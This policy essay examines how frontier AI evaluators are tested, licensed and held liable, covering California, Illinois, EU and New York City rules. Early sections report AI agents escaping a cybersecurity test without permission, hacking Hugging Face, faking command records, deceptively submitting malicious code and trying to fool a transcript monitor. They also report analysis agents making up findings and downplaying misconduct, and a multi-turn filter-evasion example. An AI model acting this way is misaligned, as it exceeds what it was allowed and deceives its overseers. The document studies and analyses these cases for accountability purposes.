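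The attack supports METR's warning but doesn't fully confirm it. OpenAI itself had launched the agents for a cybersecurity test, but they collaborated and broke out of it without permission. The warning also gave no date or probability, so few outcomes could have refuted it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more specifically that agents were noticeably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering. That finding held up fairly well in July, when the agents put great effort into trying to fool a check on their transcripts that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built.

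The public record is also incomplete. METR let companies withdraw silently from the exercise before they approved the release of any non-public information. It also says it omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Readers can't score unpublished findings, but evaluators could partly solve this by depositing dated findings and forecasts with a trusted third party, which could later publish a score without revealing anything confidential.

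### Finding planted faults

Medical laboratories can prove their competence more directly. An organiser sends them samples whose contents it already knows and compares their results with the right answers. For AI evaluators, the samples could be models or safeguards with planted faults, as in the auditing games.

Suppose a team finds 8 of 10 planted faults. Its true detection rate, p, is the share it would find in a very long series of similar tests. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the value of p at which the team would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding 8 or more:

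45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.44

The upper end is the value at which it would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding 8 or fewer:

1 − 10p⁹(1 − p) − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.97

The team might therefore miss more than half of all such faults, or almost none. A larger test narrows the range, but slowly.

| Faults found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44%–97% |
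| 16 of 20 | 56%–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66%–90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71%–87% |

If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a weak team that finds 60 per cent of faults in the long run would pass 17 per cent of the time, and a good team that finds 90 per cent would fail 7 per cent of the time. With 100 faults and a pass mark of 80, each of these mistakes would happen less than once in 1,000 tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, makes the same point about models. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 per cent may be no better.

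The test also has to include models with no planted fault, because a team that reports a fault in every model will find all ten planted faults. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, the auditors suspected every harmless model. The score should include false alarms as well as faults found.

Scores from different tests may not be comparable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the success of an audit varied greatly with how they had planted a behaviour in a model. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made auditing harder still. They have also released their 56 models, which evaluators can use for practice, but the models would make a poor exam because candidates could study them beforehand.

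Organisers could make the test more realistic by using faults that nobody planted. For example, a developer could give candidates an old version of a filter, with a jailbreak that the developer has since fixed and never published. If several teams took the same test, a regulator could compare them fairly, and the developer would learn whether they could find the kind of fault its safeguards have.

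### The Hugging Face investigation

If AI systems could do the evaluator's work, the supply of skilled people would matter less. The best public evidence on whether they can is the investigation METR and Redwood Research carried out after the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and how the investigators worked.

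Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had concealed their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The report is good evidence about the incident, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has prevented another.

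The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). That was more than three people could read in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For some of the searches, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis. Their final report was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

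METR is unusually frank about the errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the agents' technique for faking records of the commands they ran. A later search found at least 96 cases but missed others, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

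Other errors concerned judgement. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that reported this did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

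GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators caught no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one. An accounting firm would not let an employee under investigation help review the evidence, even if no one had seen them tamper with anything.

The analysis agents did better when the investigators could check their answers against something known. To check whether the transcripts were nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the action that produced each one. The agent found the action for 93 of them. With the agents' help, the investigators built a method for estimating when each action took place and tested it on about 139,000 actions whose times they knew. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

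The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they thought they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. This seems right, and it suggests how to divide the work. Agents can search, count and trace, while people check random samples, including passages the agents did not select, and make the judgements about motive and severity. The three investigators could do only some of that in six days.

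### Can AI systems audit other AI systems?

Automated auditors also had mixed results in the auditing games. Even with the best tools, the AI agent in AuditBench found the hidden behaviour only a little over half the time. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that relies less on an agent's judgement. It reports that training a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring a hidden behaviour to the surface, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The researchers have shown this only in controlled settings and have not yet compared it with other auditing methods. An auditor would also need permission to fine-tune the model.

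AI systems may be biased when they judge models like themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even if those answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names did not reduce this bias, which was slightly smaller (by about 8 per cent) when the judges knew who had written each answer.

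Judges may also favour other models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that can judge images as well as text, and found that models in Alibaba's Qwen family tended to favour one another in nine of 12 pairings. This could be because their answers were better, though *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research that adjusted for answer quality and still found a family bias. In the medical study, judges also favoured answers from their own family, but the calculation included each model's judgement of itself, so it can't show a separate preference for other models in the family.

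A model that prefers a related model's answer to a medical question won't necessarily excuse that model's misconduct. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could have a similar effect to excusing misconduct. METR did not report a comparison with another company's model, so we can't tell from this case whether GPT-5.6 Sol did this because the models were related.

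An evaluator can reduce the risk by using judge models from several developers. ISED also recommends reporting how much of the automated scoring humans checked. Evaluators inside a company could find it difficult to use a competitor's model, because the company may refuse to send confidential transcripts to the competitor's servers. Running a model with public weights on the company's own computers would avoid this, although that model might be less capable.

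### How few people can do the work

There is no reliable count of the people who can judge a frontier safeguard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, warns that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable. The available figures are rough, but all are small. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. The estimate draws on staffing at the AI companies, so many of these people would have a conflict of interest as outside evaluators.

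Some of the best-known outside evaluators are very small. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people. If every assessment took that many, METR's technical staff of about two dozen could run about four at once, with nobody left to develop new tests. The workload is also growing, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that testers were falling behind.

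Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage of evaluators. METR says it has hired researchers from top PhD programmes and given some of its contractors full-time jobs, but newcomers need experienced people to train them, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes senior people as scarce. Requiring a long track record would make the shortage worse by excluding nearly all newcomers. A large, well-designed test with planted faults would give capable newcomers another way to prove their skill, and could show a regulator that a well-known evaluator had fallen behind.

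## Who licenses or appoints evaluators?

Nobody currently needs a licence to evaluate a frontier AI system, and developers choose most of their own evaluators. New laws in California and Illinois set conditions for some of this work. In the European Union, a public authority can now choose the evaluator.

Authorities can control who evaluates in several ways:

- Licensing: nobody may do the work without an authority's permission, which usually depends on proof of competence, as it does for doctors.
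- Registration: evaluators enter their details on an official list. This can be compulsory without involving any test of skill.
- Designation: an authority recognises certain evaluators as fit for a role, but others may go on working without that status.
- Accreditation: a specialist body vouches for an evaluator's competence and impartiality.
- Appointment: an authority chooses the evaluator for a particular case.

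The main regimes differ in who may evaluate, who chooses and pays the evaluator, and what a bad evaluator stands to lose.

| Regime | Who may evaluate | Who chooses and pays | Sanction for a bad evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (designation) | Anyone, but only some will have the state's designation | The developer | Suspension or loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 (registration), from 2029 | Registered auditors only, for audits of compliance with state law | Usually the company under audit | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
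| Illinois SB 315 (compulsory audit), from 2028 | Any third party that meets the Act's conditions | The developer | None in the Act |
| EU evaluations of general-purpose models (appointment) | Experts whom the European Commission appoints | The Commission | End of the appointment |
| EU notified bodies for high-risk systems (designation) | Bodies that a member state has designated | The company that makes the system | Suspension or loss of the designation |
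| New York City Local Law 144 (compulsory audit of hiring tools) | Any independent auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | None in the law |

### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no date for the first designation.

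Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. An IVO may accept payment from the developer it assesses, at reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results. It may still hope to be hired again, which was the incentive that mattered in Gujarat.

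The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must consider grounds such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is sensible, because an evaluator that let someone steal a helpful-only model could do a lot of damage even if its reports were good.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. His early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), was stronger. Private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short, and developers of certified models would have had some protection in court. The enacted law includes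 neither certification nor that protection. It also states that the designation scheme is not an endorsement of any AI system, so a developer could truthfully say that an IVO had assessed its model, but not that California had approved it.

The other law, AB 1405, comes closer to licensing. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A team that attacked OpenAI's malware filter and reported its findings would probably not have to register. The same team would have to register if OpenAI hired it to establish whether the company was following the safety framework that California law obliges it to follow. An IVO that did such audits would presumably have to register as well, since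 neither law exempts it.

To register, an auditor has to list its certifications, describe its services in up to 500 words and submit a standard operating procedure. The procedure must include the standards the auditor applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. There is no exam, and the law doesn't require the agency to check an applicant's skill.

The competence requirement applies after registration, when the auditor takes on a job. The people it assigns must together have the knowledge and skills for that audit, much as under ISO/IEC 42006. A weak auditor could therefore register easily, and the agency might not find out until someone complained.

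Under the independence rules, an auditor may not audit a company with which it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, including any control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.

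Someone who worked for the company must wait 12 months before auditing anything they had material responsibility for there. The international certification standard requires a wait twice as long, but this rule applies only to people who worked on what is being audited. A former OpenAI engineer who had nothing to do with its filters could audit them immediately. The narrower rule seems right because the field is so short of people.

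California is more lenient about the opposite move, from auditor to developer. An individual may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but under the enacted law they can accept one as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to describe, "if appropriate", measures that the auditor thinks would reasonably address each deficiency. Certification auditors are not supposed to give such advice. Suppose that in 2029 an auditor recommends a second filter for long conversations, and the company adds one. The same auditor could probably assess the filter in 2030, because a one-line recommendation is hard to describe as materially designing a control. A detailed specification would be easier to describe that way, so an auditor that wants to return the following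 year has good reason to keep its recommendations general.

The report must also state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. A reader could then tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company and doesn't require anyone to publish it. Earlier drafts included a general duty of confidentiality, but the enacted text does not, so auditors and companies will have to settle confidentiality by contract.

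Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not prevent or punish reports by their own employees. The agency may investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The law sets no fines of its own, but removal would work like losing a licence, because unregistered auditors can't do covered audits.

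The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their profession's standards, it treats them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. It has long experience judging whether an accountant inspected records properly, but little obvious basis for judging whether one chose a good jailbreak test.

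### Annual audits in Illinois

Neither California law requires developers to be audited. Illinois was the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before this requirement applies.

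Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, no agency approves the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could meet this requirement, and that arrangement is close to the joint team that Homewood and colleagues recommend. But the developer decides whether the auditor is competent enough and pays the fee, which must not depend on the result. The Act doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

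A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture could perhaps audit Anthropic if the term covers only investments such as shares, but not if it includes their joint business group, which sells Anthropic's products. California's wording is clearer because it mentions business relationships as well as financial ones.

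The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. For security reasons, the developer may make the auditor read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The provision doesn't mention access to models. To test whether a filter performs as the developer claims in its framework, an auditor would have to argue that the test was necessary for judging compliance.

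This makes the Illinois audit a compliance review, with the usual limitation that a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The Act lets the auditor recommend improvements only to the company's policies and processes for ensuring compliance, whereas auditors in California can also recommend technical measures. The narrower scope in Illinois reduces the risk that auditors will later check safeguards they proposed.

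The auditor's report must explain any material deviation from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

The public therefore gets more than it would under AB 1405. But under the Act's audit provisions, officials are also entitled only to a redacted report, so they could struggle to tell whether the auditor missed something in the parts the developer removed.

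A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A thorough audit could cost more than the first penalty, according to estimates by Brundage and colleagues. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company from refusing an audit, but it is less likely to deter one from hiring a cheap, undemanding auditor. The Act sets no penalty for such an auditor.

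Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues, so the future of the Illinois audits also depends on federal policy.

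### The European Union

European rules provide for three kinds of outside evaluator. The first appears in the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk in question, experience evaluating models, and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. No authority certifies that they meet these conditions, so the developer must judge whether they do.

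The code lets a developer do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already been through the assessment. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are so few evaluators that a developer could realistically find nobody, but it could also cause that result by offering so little time and access that no good evaluator would apply.

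*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model on its own authority. The Commission's AI Office may do so to investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, or when a developer has not supplied enough information to establish compliance. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. These evaluations are therefore for particular cases, not a routine check before every release.

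The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it. This can include all the access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can therefore require the access that OpenAI promised in September 2026 but had not given Transluce by November.

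The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. Logs could compromise confidentiality, and a developer that saw the evaluators' requests might also train its next model on them.

The Commission can find experts through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or it can directly appoint members of the EU's scientific panel of AI experts, which advises it. According to EUR-Lex, panel members should be independent of every AI provider and be paid under the Commission's rules, so the developer neither chooses nor pays them.

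A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria, if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert doesn't keep information secure. This is a better arrangement than OpenAI's, where the company approves each member of Transluce's team.

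The independence test could be difficult to apply. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission treated every recent contract as disqualifying, the November agreements with OpenAI would rule out METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for at least a year. But the Commission only has to consider such contracts, so it might decide that METR's unpaid work at OpenAI is no obstacle to an assessment of Google.

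The Commission can fine a developer based on what the experts find. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. Neither the Illinois Act nor California's two laws on auditors let an official block a release because of an evaluator's findings.

Notified bodies are organisations that an EU member state has designated to check products against EU law. They must be independent of the companies whose products they assess, employ competent staff and avoid consultancy work that would compromise their judgement. The member state can suspend or withdraw the designation.

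For most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, the company that makes the system assesses it. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. They don't assess general-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra in their own right.

### Voluntary schemes

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, so it adds little to accountability unless the companies choose auditors who are willing to report findings that embarrass them.

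The British government has focused on individual assessors. In a September 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to convene a group of organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance, a framework of the skills it requires, and guidance on the information assessors need. These could later form the basis for certifying or registering professionals. The plan avoids imposing requirements before there is agreement on what a competent assessor should know, but until certification exists, it gives buyers no easy way to tell which assessors are competent.

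### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results. An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors don't need a licence, and there is no register of them.

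The law requires a simple calculation. If a tool selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit, although an employer might be embarrassed to publish a low figure.

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. Employers that published neither may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider usually can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that doesn't use such a tool.

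The city did not do much better at finding violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two, which is unsurprising because job applicants rarely know how an employer screened them. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

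Licensing auditors would not have fixed any of this, because most employers never showed that they had hired an auditor. Illinois should avoid the worst of the problem because its law covers a few very large companies, defined by revenue and computing power, and officials will notice if one of them sends no report. They may find it harder to notice when a report that arrives on time is inadequate.

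### The case for and against licensing

The number of audits is likely to grow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If states require more audits, they will have to decide whether to restrict who may carry them out.

The main argument for licensing is that the public can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. A developer probably can, but it may prefer the bad one. If an authority tested evaluators before they could work, for example by asking them to find planted faults, readers would not have to rely on the developer's choice. AB 1405 makes auditors register but doesn't test them, so readers will learn little about an auditor's competence from registration alone.

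Licensing also makes evaluators more accountable, because an authority can take the licence away. Without licensing, an evaluator that loses one client over a dishonest report can look for another. The penalty can be severe, as it was for Arthur Andersen. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm's business had already collapsed.

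Such a severe penalty is hard to use in a small field. When Andersen collapsed, four other large accounting firms could take over its clients. If only three organisations could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a regulator might hesitate to strike one off, and the organisation would know that. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a period of supervised work, would be more credible.

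A licence also doesn't change the incentive to please a client. Andersen was licensed throughout the years it approved Enron's accounts. In Gujarat, the regulator had approved the auditors who wrongly reported that plants complied. A licence shows that someone can do the work, and it might deter outright fraud. It would probably do less for honesty than having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator.

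The strongest argument against licensing is that skilled evaluators are scarce. Any requirement that takes time and money to meet will favour large firms over small groups of specialists. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep their records for ten years, which is routine for an accounting firm but a burden for a team of six researchers. Its separate route for accountants may also favour large firms, although Homewood and colleagues rated the largest accounting firms low for AI expertise. A full licence could easily exclude some of the people who are best at breaking safeguards.

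Another danger is capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, but their companies have an interest in criteria that suit the evaluators they prefer. Established evaluators might also push to require years of experience that newcomers can't have. The agency has to publish its criteria and report the groups' findings to the legislature, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

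Opponents mostly argue that the state laws have come too early. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. According to Citizen Portal's summary, the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee that the register in a draft of AB 1405 was premature because nobody had objective standards for judging auditors, and that it could lead to audits of questionable quality.

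Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already perform the audits. He was probably too optimistic if he meant that either kind could do the work alone. Together they could manage a compliance review, which is all that Illinois requires. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to undergo these audits, both supported the bill, so they can't have considered the lack of agreed standards prohibitive.

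The objection is stronger against rules about methods than against rules about conduct. Banning evaluators from auditing their own work and requiring them to state what they could not examine will make as much sense in ten years as they do now. But a compulsory benchmark might be useless within a year, since tests have already lost value when models learned to recognise them. AB 1405 largely reflects this difference, as it fixes the rules of conduct in law but calls for auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones exist. SB 813 also directs the agency to review its criteria regularly.

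Licensing makes more sense for findings that a safeguard works than for findings that it fails. A working jailbreak is convincing no matter who found it, but a report that a safeguard is sound is only as credible as the evaluator. A state could therefore let anyone look for faults and require a license only for the reports that developers use to show they have met a legal duty.

Even for those reports, designating evaluators is better than requiring a licence while evaluators are so scarce. An authority could designate evaluators separately for biology, cybersecurity and the review of company records, after a practical test in each, and let others keep working without the title. It could make the designation a compulsory licence in a field once there were enough evaluators that losing one would not leave the field short.

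## Who is responsible when an approved safeguard fails?

Even a well-qualified evaluator will sometimes report that a safeguard works shortly before an attacker gets past it. Someone then has to repair the safeguard, and someone may have to pay for the harm, but neither is necessarily the party that should have found the fault.

### One fault from discovery to closure

Suppose an outside tester finds that a malware filter reads only the last 40 messages of a conversation. An attacker can describe the malware in the first message, chat about something else for 40 messages, and then ask the model to write the program they discussed earlier. The developer's engineers extend the filter to 100 messages, and the company releases the model. A month later, a criminal uses the same trick with 120 messages.

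| Task | Who normally does it | When it is complete | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Outside testers, the developer's staff or users | The developer can reproduce the failure | The testers have too little time or the wrong version |
| Prescribe the repair | The developer's engineers, sometimes on a tester's advice | They have found the cause and chosen a fix | They fix the example but not the cause |
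| Carry out the repair | The developer's engineers | The fix is running in every product that needs it | It reaches the chat app but not the version sold to other companies |
| Verify the repair | Ideally someone who neither proposed nor made it; often only the developer | The original attack and variants of it fail against the version in use | Nobody has agreed to do it |
| Decide on release | The developer's managers, or a regulator with the power to block it | Someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk | The release date arrives before the retest |
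| Answer for harm | Usually the developer, sometimes the deployer, rarely the evaluator | The claimants have received compensation, or a court has rejected their claims | The responsible company can't pay |

Verifying a fix is the task most likely to be no one's responsibility. The tester's contract may end with the first report of a fault in a filter. The developer then marks the fault as fixed, and a compliance auditor confirms that the developer did so within the 30 days its framework allows. A bank that wants to use the model reads that outsiders have tested the filter. Each party may have done what it agreed to do, even though nobody tested the repaired filter with a longer conversation.

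Outsiders did not confirm OpenAI's final repair of GPT-5.5's safeguards, or the patches it made after the monitoring review in the summer of 2026. The November agreements don't clearly solve this problem, because none of the four assignments ITPro describes is specifically to retest a repaired safeguard.

Before testing begins, a contract could name who will retest a safeguard after it is repaired and require the developer to hand over the repaired version by a set date. If the developer released the model before the retest, it would have to state publicly that no outside party had verified the repair.

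A tester that suggested the 100-message limit and later assesses it faces a self-review threat, because it is judging its own advice. It may also worry that a bad result would become evidence that the advice was negligent. If the filter fails, the developer can blame the tester's advice, and the tester can blame the developer's engineering. The developer should therefore record that it chose the repair, and a different team should check the repair. If no other team has the skill, the report should disclose that the tester assessed its own suggestion.

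### The developer's continuing responsibility

AI companies generally accept that an outside evaluation doesn't transfer responsibility to the evaluator. When Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, it wrote that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" but make it easier to verify, and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected calls for a slowdown but similarly said that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

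It makes sense to start by holding the developer responsible, because it knows the most about its model and earns money from it. The developer can also withdraw the model or delay a release, which an evaluator usually can't do. If an audit moved responsibility to the evaluator, the developer would have less reason to look for faults the evaluator had missed.

But even with a statement of responsibility, who must pay for harm depends on the law. In California, people are generally liable for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analyses a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law in October 2025 and covers companies that develop, modify or use AI, so deployers can't use that argument either. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care,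 or that someone else was partly at fault.

### What the evaluator owes

An evaluator has separate duties, starting with reporting the limits of its work. If the tester of the malware filter never tried conversations longer than 50 messages, the report should give that number. Writing only "We tested long conversations" could lead a reader to believe that the tests covered the attack that later succeeded.

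Evaluators can publish their concerns only if their contracts allow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes rules for this that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish almost anything, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. They would also assess whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether anything important was removed. These terms are better than the ones OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, who reviewed its monitoring but could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

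Some findings are too urgent to wait for the final report. Suppose an evaluator discovers in the first week of a two-month assessment that the malware filter is off for thousands of customers. The evaluator should tell the developer immediately, because the developer can switch it on. If the developer does nothing, the evaluator needs someone else to tell privately, because publishing the details could help attackers.

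Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, a financial auditor that finds a likely illegal act must inform the company's managers and make sure its audit committee knows. If the act is material and the managers don't deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the company doesn't, the auditor must send the Commission its own report, even if it resigns. Private parties can't sue the auditor over what that report says.

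AI evaluators would benefit from a similar rule, especially its protection from lawsuits. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would partly meet this need. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license auditors, receive their results, and be able to refer problems to the Attorney General. But a referral after an audit may come too late for a fault that attackers are already using. An emergency rule would also need to set a deadline and name an official with the technical knowledge to act.

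An evaluator should also correct a report that turns out to be wrong. In *Fischer v Kletz* (1967), investors alleged that the accounting firm Peat Marwick, while doing separate consulting work for the freight company Yale Express, learned that figures it had audited for the company were false and kept quiet. A federal court in New York refused to dismiss the case. US auditing standards now require auditors to act if they discover facts that existed when they issued their report and would have changed it. If the client won't tell the people relying on the report, the auditor must notify the regulator and, where practicable, those people.

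This rule distinguishes a report that was wrong from one that is out of date. If testers truthfully report that they found no jailbreak in two weeks, a jailbreak discovered in the third week doesn't make their report false. But if they learn that the developer gave them a version with a stricter filter than the public product has, they should correct their conclusion, because it never applied to that product. The enacted text of SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires designated auditors to report every year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence. It doesn't expressly require them to correct an earlier audit, although an auditor can lose its designation over a misleading report.

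### Suing an evaluator in the United States

Negligent misrepresentation means giving others false information without taking reasonable care. The law on it largely determines whether someone who relied on a careless evaluation can recover their losses. American courts developed this law mainly in cases about accountants.

In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a lender relied on an accounting firm's certificate for a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to hold the firm liable to the lender for negligence alone. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, and extreme carelessness could be evidence of it.

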